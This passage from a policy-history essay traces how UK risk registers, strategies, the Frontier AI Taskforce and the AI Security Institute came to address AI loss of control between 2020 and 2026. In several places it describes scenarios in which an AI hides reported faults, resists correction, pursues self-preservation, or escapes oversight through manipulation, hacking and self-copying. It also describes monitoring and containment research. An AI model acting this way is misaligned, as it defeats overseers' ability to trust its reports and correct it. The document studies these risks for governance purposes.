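An entry for AI might not have achieved much by itself. The government had ranked pandemic flu as a top-tier risk since 2010. In 2016 a large exercise called Cygnus showed that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic, but the government had not acted on its central lessons by the time Covid-19 arrived. The Cabinet Office team that ran the risk assessment had no power to audit departments' plans. The committee also blamed the Treasury's practice of discounting future benefits, which makes it harder to justify spending now to prevent a disaster that may be decades away.

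### What the Lords heard about AI

The committee began work in October 2020 and took evidence from 85 witnesses. Its members were well placed to ask about extreme risks from AI. Lord Rees, the astronomer, had co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and Lord Browne was a visiting researcher there. Whittlestone and Hobson explained how they defined and classified extreme risks, including existential ones, in *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee*.

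AI was one of the committee's case studies. At the committee's hearing on technology on 13 January 2021, Stephen Cave argued that AI should not be an entry in the register. He said that a committee studying the steam engine 200 years ago might have worried about exploding boilers and missed the industrialisation of war and the growth of cities. He noted that the existing assessment concentrated on two digital dangers, cyber attacks and disinformation. He thought officials should instead start with outcomes they want to avoid, such as civil unrest or the collapse of vital infrastructure, and ask how AI might make each more likely.

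Simon Beard of CSER thought the assessment method gave a lot of attention to attacks, a reasonable amount to accidents and very little to dangers that arise from how whole systems work. He blamed this partly on the assessment's origins in security, which also explained why it was secret and so did not go through normal peer review. He had found a similar problem at the MOD, which assessed the risks of new technology when buying equipment, but only under current conditions, without considering how the equipment would interact with the technologies of 10 or 20 years later.

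Beard's evidence gives some support to the theory that security thinking prioritises dangers from an enemy. But he was describing the method as a whole, and the list was clearly not limited to enemies, since it included floods and industrial accidents.

Misaligned AI hardly came up. John Thornhill of the Financial Times mentioned that experts disagreed about existential risk, with Stuart Russell at one end of the debate and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at the other. When Lord Rees asked the witnesses to look further ahead, he asked about cyber attacks. Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce said that people were not yet having proper discussions about AI safety and needed to start soon. The committee's final report included separate case studies on climate change, severe space weather and biological security, but not on AI.

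Cave's proposal would improve planning for many of AI's effects. If a power station fails, people need heat and light whether the cause was a storm, a hacker or faulty software. The proposal is less suited to loss of control, because recovery may be impossible if an AI system resists correction. The best chance to prevent it is while engineers are designing and training the system, so officials have to study the cause as well as the outcome.

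### Recommendations and results

The committee found that the two-year horizon suited neither slow-moving risks nor unlikely disasters. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told it that with a two-year outlook "you get the wrong answer". The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, had asked officials to record a risk's "velocity", meaning how quickly it could go from unlikely to likely.

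The committee wanted planners to concentrate on the common consequences of emergencies and to keep a short separate list of very severe risks that needed special plans. It also recommended a classification by Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher, that groups risks by how governments should manage them. One group, "Pandora's box", contains risks whose likelihood and impact are both uncertain and whose damage would be widespread, lasting and irreversible. Misaligned AI would fit in that group without anyone having to invent a precise probability for it.

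The government accepted part of this programme in its Resilience Framework of December 2022, promising a risk assessment that would look further ahead, use several scenarios, include outside challenge and cover slow-moving risks.

| The committee's recommendation | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Look five years ahead | Adopted for accidents and natural hazards; kept two years for deliberate attacks |
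| Assess unlikely and slow-moving risks over 15 years | Published a separate analysis of medium and long-term risks in 2025 |
| Publish what is not a direct danger to national security | Released more detail from 2023, but not the full assessment |
| Create an independent office under a Chief Risk Officer | Created a Head of Resilience inside the Cabinet Office |

The longer horizon was an improvement, but anyone in 2022 who expected AGI in the 2030s or later would still have placed it outside that horizon. Without an independent office, outsiders still had little power to make officials examine a danger that departments had overlooked.

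In the January 2023 debate, Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the committee, described AGI, along with climate change, as a "generational" risk that the government had not adequately assessed or planned for (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). His comment carries some weight because the committee had read one of the two classified versions of the assessment in June 2021. He did not reveal its contents, and the other version, which was classified at a higher level, may have contained more.

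### AI becomes a "chronic risk"

The public register of December 2020 had no entry for AI. The Resilience Framework was mainly about how to assess and prepare for risks of all kinds, and gave AI no category of its own. The register of August 2023, published as ministers were preparing for the Bletchley Park summit, classed AI as a "chronic risk". In its *Foreword*, a minister wrote that technologies such as AI were bringing opportunities "but also a number of risks".

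The register treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem that gradually damages the economy, society or national security. Acute risks are sudden events, such as explosions, that need an emergency response. The register included scenarios and scores for acute risks, but only a short description of AI. Its examples of harm from AI were more disinformation, which is a danger of hostile use, and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled AI badly, which is a danger of falling behind. The examples did not include loss of control, which the National AI Strategy had described two years earlier.

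The label suits some of AI's effects, such as the gradual loss of jobs or of trust in what people read, but it suits loss of control less well. The conditions for such a disaster might build up over years, but the disaster itself could be sudden. Officials who plan only for the gradual build-up will have no emergency plan for the disaster.

### What a fuller assessment would have involved

In the same month as the register, researchers at the Turing Institute's security centre and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a guide for British policymakers that described Britain as "inadequately resilient". Jess Whittlestone, who co-wrote the guide, had commented on drafts of the Defence AI Strategy.

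The guide describes where harm could begin at each stage of an AI system's life. During design, training and testing, a model may acquire dangerous abilities or learn the wrong aim. In the guide's made-up example, developers ask a medical system to find drugs that prevent cancer, and it chooses ones that also kill healthy cells. During early use, accidents have three main causes: unfamiliar inputs make the system malfunction, its goal differs subtly from what its developers meant, or people cannot monitor or control it well enough. The last stage is the system's spread through society over the longer term.

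For example, an AI agent that balances supply and demand on a power grid might learn during training to reduce the number of reported faults by hiding them. Testers could look for this. After the operator installs the agent, engineers would need to be able to see what it was doing and switch it off. Ten years later, if the operator has stopped teaching staff to run the grid by hand, switching it off might itself cause a blackout. The government's existing method would start with the blackout and plan the response. The guide's method would also identify three earlier points at which someone could prevent it.

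Janjeva and colleagues wanted developers to tell regulators more about their models, and the government to collect reports of AI accidents systematically and measure trends in the field, so that such problems would be noticed in time. They called for the most capable models to be assessed before release and monitored afterwards. They also wanted ministers to rule out autonomous AI agents in parts of vital infrastructure, including the power supply and the nuclear deterrent, and to consider licensing developers.

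Much of this was feasible before ChatGPT. The 2021 strategy had promised to monitor progress in AI, and collecting accident reports does not require forecasting when AGI will arrive. The researchers also noted that experts had worried about loss of control since at least 1972. One large gap in their guide, as a replacement for the register, is that it does not try to measure or compare risks. A minister could use it to make AI safer, but not to decide whether to spend the next £100 million on AI safety or flood defences.

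### The registers of 2025 and 2026

The January 2025 register again described AI as a chronic risk. That July the government published its first separate assessment of medium and long-term dangers, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 risks in seven themes. One is listed in the contents as "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)". The word "capability" allows for danger from what a system can do, as well as from how people use it. The entry is about four pages long and sits between one on the dominance of large technology companies and one on challenges to international institutions.

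The main register still covers sudden events. In October 2025 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said it dealt with separate emergencies likely in the next two to five years (Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change*, 2025). He was answering a question about climate tipping points, another danger that builds slowly and may then become irreversible. He added that officials considered long-term trends when judging how likely or severe sudden events might be.

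That month the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", as quoted by the House of Lords Library. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios for a loss of control over AI. Jarvis did not commit to including them, but said that the government kept all its risks under review and pointed to the chronic risks analysis and to a separate AI risk register at the technology department.

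Jarvis's answer shows how much had changed since 2021, when no public risk document covered the subject. By 2026 the government had an AI entry in its long-term analysis, and a department kept a register of AI risks. But the main public register still had no scenario for a loss of control. Emergency planners and businesses use that register to decide what to prepare for.

The next edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. It added seven risks, including several cyber threats and interference in elections and other democratic processes, according to the trade publication Defence Online (2026). The publication's report mentions that AI is making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common, which is again a danger of hostile use.

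## The government's turn to AI safety in 2023 and what it took from earlier documents

The risk register of August 2023 appeared during a much faster change in policy. In March that year, ministers still described advanced AI mainly as something Britain had to be good at. By November they had hosted an international summit on its dangers and founded an institute to test the most capable models. The institute grew out of a body first described in a security paper as a project for national advantage.

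### From sovereign capability to safety

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | The government publishes the Integrated Review Refresh, which announces a taskforce on foundation models |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training more powerful models |
| 29 March | The government publishes its white paper on AI regulation |
| 24 April | Ministers give the Foundation Model Taskforce £100 million |
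| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Hundreds of researchers and executives sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| June | Sunak announces a summit, and Ian Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce |
| 7 September | The taskforce adds "Frontier AI" to its name |
| 26 October | Sunak presents the government's papers on the risks of frontier AI |
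| 1–2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park, and Sunak launches the AI Safety Institute |

The UK Government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023) updated the 2021 Review after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its chapter on strategic advantage announced the taskforce and gave the launch of ChatGPT and Google's announcement of its rival, Bard, as the reason for acting. The passage does not mention safety. The taskforce was to "advance UK sovereign capability" in foundation models, meaning Britain's ability to build and run them without depending on other countries, and one of its first tasks was to propose a mission for raising that capability.

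In April, Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave the taskforce its money and modelled it on the one that had bought Covid-19 vaccines. They now wanted the models to be safe and reliable, but also widely adopted by businesses and public services. In June they appointed Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups. Two months earlier, he had argued in the Financial Times that companies should slow down what he called a race to "God-like AI". Within six months, the plan had changed from building models to testing those built by others. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team that could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI".

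At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety and agreed to an international review of the science, according to the *Fourth progress report* of the new AI Safety Institute (AISI). The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) include a discussion of losing control of frontier AI. Ministers also promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding annually for the rest of the decade, provided that AISI could show it still needed the money.

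In the Refresh, Sunak had called China an "epoch-defining challenge" and named climate change as a subject for cooperation. Eight months later, Britain discussed AI safety with Chinese officials at the summit. The MOD had written in 2022 that engaging potential adversaries on AI was critical. The summit partly did this, but it was about civilian models and was Downing Street's project.

### What the March and October papers said about losing control

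In its March white paper, the UK Government proposed a central team to monitor AI risks that no single regulator covered. These would include "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", which it classed as high-impact but low-probability. It did not explain how AGI might cause an existential disaster. It called alignment research important, but thought it "premature" to introduce rules specifically for foundation models because they might stifle innovation. It also raised the possibility of monitoring the computing power used to train large models, perhaps with a legal duty to report the largest ones.

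The October discussion paper has a whole section on loss of control.

| Question | White paper, March | Discussion paper, October |
|---|---|---|
| Was it government policy? | Yes | No |
| What is the danger? | Existential risk from AGI | People hand control to AI, or AI takes it |
| What would cause it? | Not explained | Competition, overreliance, hostile users or unintended goals |
| How likely is it? | Low probability | Disputed; many experts think it very unlikely, and many think it a real possibility |
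| What should happen next? | A central team monitors it | More research and international cooperation |

The UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* describes two ways in which people could lose control. In one, organisations hand control over by letting AI make more decisions, because it is cheaper or better than people or because a competitor is doing the same. The more they depend on it, the harder it becomes to take the decisions back. Suppose two rival navies let software direct their patrols because each fears the other will react faster. After ten years, neither has enough officers who can do the job. Switching the software off would leave a fleet almost useless for months, so neither government dares to, even if the software has begun to take risks that nobody approved.

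In the other scenario, an AI system actively reduces human control. It would need both a tendency to do this and the ability to succeed. A hostile user might create the tendency by giving the system a goal such as preserving itself. Faulty training might also create it by leaving the system with an unintended goal, which it may achieve more fully if people cannot interfere. The relevant abilities include manipulating people, breaking into computers and making copies of itself online. As evidence of manipulation, the government cited an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of an opinionated language model. In a later survey, they agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often. The government judged that the systems of 2023 were not yet capable enough to pose a significant risk of this kind.

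None of the 2021 and 2022 papers explained the danger in such detail. The Integrated Review and the Defence AI Strategy treated rivalry between states as a reason to adopt AI quickly, whereas the October 2023 paper listed "economic and geopolitical incentives" among the reasons why people might hand over control.

A companion paper by the Government Office for Science, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, was more cautious. It concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, though many experts thought this highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, a system would have to gain control of critical systems, outpace the safeguards and avoid being switched off. The paper also considered misalignment, overreliance and a case in which many essential systems are built on one company's model and then fail in unexpected ways.

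The experts the officials consulted gave dates for the first AGI ranging from 2025 to 2070, and some expected that nobody would ever build one. The officials doubted that AGI was a useful concept, because the danger depends on what a system can do and how people use it. A model that was far better than people at hacking but worse at most other things could still do great harm. Their reasoning improved on the National AI Strategy, which had tied its concern about extreme risks to AGI.

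The March white paper and the October discussion paper differ partly because they are different types of document. The UK Government stated that the discussion paper did not represent its policy, so officials could describe alarming possibilities without committing ministers to a response. The summit and the institute are better evidence that ministers had changed their minds. Their position on legislation had changed very little. In his October speech, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, much as the white paper had.

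### Words and citations

The 2023 Refresh repeats much of the 2021 Review's language, including strategic advantage and the own-collaborate-access framework. It names AI as one of five priority technologies and promises "assured access" to each. The 2021 Review had not said whether Britain should own AI, but the plan for sovereign capability suggests that ministers now wanted to own at least some of it. The repeated phrases concern advantage, however, and mattered less as the taskforce turned to safety, so their reuse does not show that the earlier papers prepared that turn.

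The earlier documents' terms for risk carried over less well. The white paper's reference to existential risk from AGI is close to one in the National AI Strategy of 2021, and its category of unlikely but severe events resembles one in the 2021 Review. But by October, officials mostly wrote about "frontier AI" and "loss of control", which had not been standard terms in the earlier strategies. Markus Anderljung, Jess Whittlestone and other researchers had used "frontier AI" in a widely read paper in July 2023 that proposed rules for such models. Anderljung and Whittlestone had also commented on drafts of the Defence AI Strategy a year earlier.

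The citations in the UK Government's white paper show a similar pattern. The paper cited the National AI Strategy for the general aim of regulating AI well while supporting innovation, but cited nothing for its sentence on existential risk. On monitoring AI, it cited a 2021 paper by Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. On tracking computing power, it cited evidence that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) submitted to a government review in 2022. Ideas from before ChatGPT did reach officials, but the citations on monitoring and computing power are to outside researchers, not to the security papers.

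The Refresh names the National AI Strategy among the documents that support the 2021 Review, but not the Defence AI Strategy. The taskforce's first report cites none of the earlier strategies, and in it Hogarth wrote that his team had worked "from a standing start". New organisations often present their work as new, and government papers often fail to credit their predecessors. Still, the MOD had made a commitment on existential risk only fifteen months earlier, which would have been natural to mention.

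### People and institutions

The taskforce's advisory board was the clearest link with the security departments. Three of its seven initial members were security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The others were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard, and Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who was helping to prepare the summit.

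Keast-Butler became GCHQ's director only in May 2023, so she was not leading the agency when it dismissed human-like AI as science fiction in 2021. Her place on the board is therefore weak evidence that GCHQ had been working on the problem since then. Van Someren is a better link to that period because he had been in post since 2021 and also contributed to the Government Office for Science's paper on future risks.

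The Frontier AI Taskforce said it needed security officials because several risks from frontier systems "touch areas of national security". Its main examples were cyber attacks and biological weapons, both dangers of hostile use. The third October paper, on generative AI up to 2025, fits this explanation. It drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, and forecast that AI would mostly amplify existing threats. The security agencies therefore had something to contribute in 2023, but the published papers do not show that the agencies supplied the ideas about misaligned AI.

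The MOD had a smaller part. It had no representative on the initial board and was not on the taskforce's first list of partners. MOD officials did contribute to the Government Office for Science's paper, along with officials from 17 other public bodies. Collins's job covered defence, but he worked at the centre of government. This was a modest role for a department that had promised in 2022 to consider existential risks from AI, although it may have done more in private.

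People outside the security departments also connected the two periods. Tom Rodden, who had been the culture department's chief scientific adviser when it published the National AI Strategy, advised on the 2023 paper as a professor at Nottingham. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield also advised on it. They were at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where several of the researchers who had seen the MOD's drafts worked. When the March white paper came out, CSER quoted its wording on existential risk with approval and offered to advise the government on implementing the paper. A small group of academics had offered much the same help in 2021 and 2022, but ministers were more willing to accept it in 2023.

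The government reused some institutions as well. The taskforce was part of the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created in February 2023. According to the Refresh, the department would absorb the Office for Science and Technology Strategy, created in 2021 to pursue national advantage, and the Government Office for Science, whose work on future trends had informed the 2021 Review. The department's secretary of state, who was responsible for the taskforce, also gained a permanent seat on the National Security Council, where the country's most senior ministers discussed security. This seat was one result of the 2021 Review's treatment of technology as a source of national power.

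It is hard to say how much the seat mattered, because Hogarth also reported directly to the Prime Minister. His director, Ollie Ilott, came from Sunak's private office and had earlier run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Downing Street's data scientists helped provide computing power. Sunak's support and the methods officials had learned in the pandemic probably contributed more to the taskforce's speed than any national security committee did.

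### What else pushed ministers

There is a strong case that ChatGPT was the main cause of the turn, because the government cited it as a reason for creating the taskforce. But it does not explain why the taskforce moved from building models to testing them. When the white paper was published on 29 March, ChatGPT had been available for four months and GPT-4 for two weeks, and ministers still thought it was too early to regulate such models. Officials may not have had time to respond to GPT-4, since a white paper takes months to draft, but something also changed over the next two months.

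The March open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, made a pause in AI development front-page news. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and began warning about the technology. On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Downing Street's account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. Six days later, all three signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, Hayward (2023) contrasted the statement with a government that was "keenly light touch". Sunak announced the summit a week after the statement.

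The companies had interests of their own, since a reputation for building powerful technology attracts investors, and strict rules can be easier for a large company to follow than for its smaller competitors. Officials at the Government Office for Science wrote that many of the experts who said AGI was imminent had a commercial interest in it, and that this was highly likely to influence what people in the industry said in public and in private. Even so, seven of the people the officials thanked by name worked at Google DeepMind. The government could not easily avoid the companies, because few others knew what the newest models could do.

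Researchers and campaigners also pressed ministers, and several had done so before ChatGPT became famous. In its *Response to the 'Integrated Review Refresh 2023'* (2023), the think tank CLTR welcomed the emphasis on resilience but repeated its call for the "three lines" model of managing extreme risks. It had made the same case to a parliamentary inquiry in November 2022. CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), sent to the technology department later that year, described how much had happened since March, including greater concern about risks to society as a whole. CLTR had an interest in drawing attention to its own subject, but its account is consistent with the dates of these events.

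The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that had organised the May statement, became one of the taskforce's partners. Bengio, who had signed both the letter and the statement, joined its board. The taskforce also recruited researchers who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California, founded by Stuart Russell, whose book the National AI Strategy had cited in 2021. The strategy and the taskforce therefore drew on the same body of research, though the taskforce could have done so without anyone there having read the strategy.

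Sunak's own interest mattered because he controlled the resources that let the taskforce move quickly. He had lived in California and was enthusiastic about technology. In June 2023 he said he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. In October he said that "the responsible thing for me to do" was to address people's fears about AI directly. He was also far behind in the polls, and had good reason to look for a subject on which Britain could lead. His wish to lead on AI safety was also competitive, though less dangerous than a race to deploy weapons first.

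Donelan gave a similar account in her foreword to *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK Government's 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper. She wrote that reports by her department and the Government Office for Science had "laid the groundwork" for the international agreement on reviewing the science of AI safety, and cited the discussion paper of October 2023. Donelan was one of the people best placed to describe the turn, and she dated its groundwork to 2023. However, ministers naturally prefer to credit work done under their own leadership, so her account does not show that earlier papers were irrelevant.

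The strategies of 2021 and 2022 can't explain the timing of the change, because they were already available before it, but they might explain why Britain responded as it did. People in France and Germany also used ChatGPT and read the open letters, but their governments did not found AI safety institutes in 2023. The United States did announce one, in the same week as the summit. However, Britain also differed from France and Germany in having DeepMind, research centres on existential risk at Cambridge and Oxford, and a prime minister keen on the subject. Any of these could have produced the same result without the strategies.

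### Money and staff before the turn

If the diversion reading is right, money and officials should have gone to adopting AI, with little going to extreme risks. The public figures are incomplete, but they fit this pattern.

| | Building and adopting AI | Extreme risks from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money before 2023 | Nearly £1 billion for a civilian partnership with industry, plus an unknown share of £6.6 billion for defence research | No sum in any of the strategies |
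| Organisations before 2023 | Two MOD bodies for AI, and the Office for AI | The Office for AI, as a coordinator with no budget for the task |
| New money in spring 2023 | About £900 million for computing | Part of the taskforce's £100 million |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Public research funders had paid for work on trustworthy autonomous systems before 2023, and some of it could help make highly capable AI safer. Safety researchers can also use a national supercomputer. Even the taskforce's £100 million was small beside other security spending. The Refresh gave defence an extra £5 billion over two years, fifty times as much, mainly for nuclear programmes and stocks of conventional weapons.

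According to Hogarth, when he arrived in June 2023 the technology department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join two months earlier. By September, the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of frontier experience between them, compared with Rajkumar's three.

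Hogarth was recruiting at the time, and a low starting point made his progress look better. He counted years of experience instead of people, so his figures cannot be used to work out the size of the team. His count also covered only one department, and GCHQ and the MOD's science laboratory had their own AI specialists. But it is still strong evidence about whether the government kept its promises of 2021. The Office for AI, which was part of the new department, was supposed to coordinate the assessment of long-term risks. If it had found or hired specialists for that work, at least some of them should have been there when he arrived.

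Most of the expertise therefore came from outside government. Yarin Gal, the taskforce's research director, came from Oxford, and David Krueger from Cambridge helped plan the research. ARC Evals, an American non-profit, tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, an ability the October paper included in its account of loss of control. Trail of Bits, a private company, worked on cyber security. Leading AI companies promised access to their models. In 2024, about a year after the taskforce started hiring, AISI had over 30 technical researchers.

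The government might have had few safety specialists whatever it had written in its strategies, so their scarcity does not prove that the pursuit of advantage displaced them. Hogarth described such researchers as among the hardest people in the world to hire, and the MOD also struggled to find the skills it needed, even though it badly wanted to adopt AI.

The March white paper comes closest to showing that ministers considered the danger and chose to develop AI quickly anyway. In it, the government named existential risk but declined to regulate foundation models for the sake of innovation. It was concerned there with British businesses rather than military power. The security papers may have encouraged the same preference by presenting leadership in AI as a national necessity, but officials who wanted economic growth had enough reason to make that choice without them.

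The events of 2023 meet Floyd's test for securitisation more clearly than anything in the earlier papers. Ministers identified a danger and cited it to justify creating an organisation and hiring people to deal with it. They did not claim the exceptional powers that Wæver associates with security. The taskforce followed ordinary Treasury controls, ministers answered to Parliament for it, and the companies' promises of access were voluntary.

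### The security label after 2023

The government continued to treat AI as a contest. In a foreword to the Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy*, the former foreign secretary Lord Hague wrote that AI was so promising and so dangerous that Britain's priority must be to ensure that it and the West led the field. The National Security Strategy of June 2025, published under Labour, took a similar view of technology. One of its three aims was to increase Britain's "sovereign and asymmetric capabilities", and it listed AI among the technologies in which the country needed an edge. The strategy thus returned to the word "sovereign", which had described the taskforce's first purpose in March 2023.

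In February 2025, Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, partly because ministers thought it did too little to address national security. Three days later, they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the House of Lords Library, the new name was meant to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications". The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI and with the MOD's science laboratory on frontier risks, which gave the MOD a more definite role than in 2023.

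The renamed institute dropped bias from its work but kept loss of control, even though loss of control involves no criminal or foreign enemy. One team studies how to stop AI systems from undermining human control, for example by having one system flag another's suspicious behaviour for people to check. Another team funds research on alignment, including methods that need little human supervision. AISI reported in its review of the year that it also ran exercises with national security partners in 2025 to help them plan for new capabilities.

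Later that year, in his public annual threat update on 16 October, Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, asked the agencies to consider autonomous systems that might escape human control. He said he was not predicting "Hollywood movie scenarios", and that AI might never "mean" Britain harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore the harm it could do. McCallum mentioned films to separate a serious question from its fictional versions, whereas GCHQ had invoked them in 2021 to set general AI aside.

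His speech is good evidence that security officials can recognise dangers with no enemy behind them, but weaker evidence of what MI5 was doing. He called the risks potential and future ones and described no programme of work beyond saying that the agency was "on the case". An intelligence agency also has an interest in presenting new dangers as its responsibility. Still, he named the AI Security Institute alongside MI5 and GCHQ as an organisation that should be thinking about the problem, which no one could have done before the government turned to AI safety in 2023.

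Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, took up McCallum's warning in a question for a short debate in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026. He asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. The House of Lords Library's briefing listed the institute's research and the technology department's Central AI Risk Function, which the government had set up in autumn 2023, as the March white paper had proposed. The briefing also described a report the government had commissioned from the research organisation RAND on preparing for an emergency in which people lose control of an AI system.

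RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect it. It also recommended that developers have procedures for raising the alarm and containing a system quickly, and that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents. The 2021 and 2022 strategies had lacked this kind of practical plan, but the government did not have to follow RAND's advice.

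The briefing also recorded that Britain had no legislation specifically about AI. Before the 2024 election, Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and it repeated the promise in that year's King's Speech. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that she was considering action in specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill". The government had also agreed to put the institute on a statutory footing, but it had not published a bill to do so when the Lords briefing appeared.

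By then, experts judged that AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but the institute had found that some of the abilities they would need to do so were improving. The UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quotes the minister Kanishka Narayan on the value of understanding systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". It also quotes Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Before joining the government, she had helped to found the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research centre where Anderljung worked when he commented on the MOD's strategy.

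Andy Burnham's government took over these arrangements in the summer of 2026. That year's public documents still divided the subject between departments. Ministers referred MPs to the institute and the technology department on loss of control, while the October answer on military AI was mainly about diplomacy. The MOD's 2022 strategy had covered existential risk and military AI in the same chapter, but by 2026 the civilian institute was doing most of the visible work on systems that people might not be able to control.
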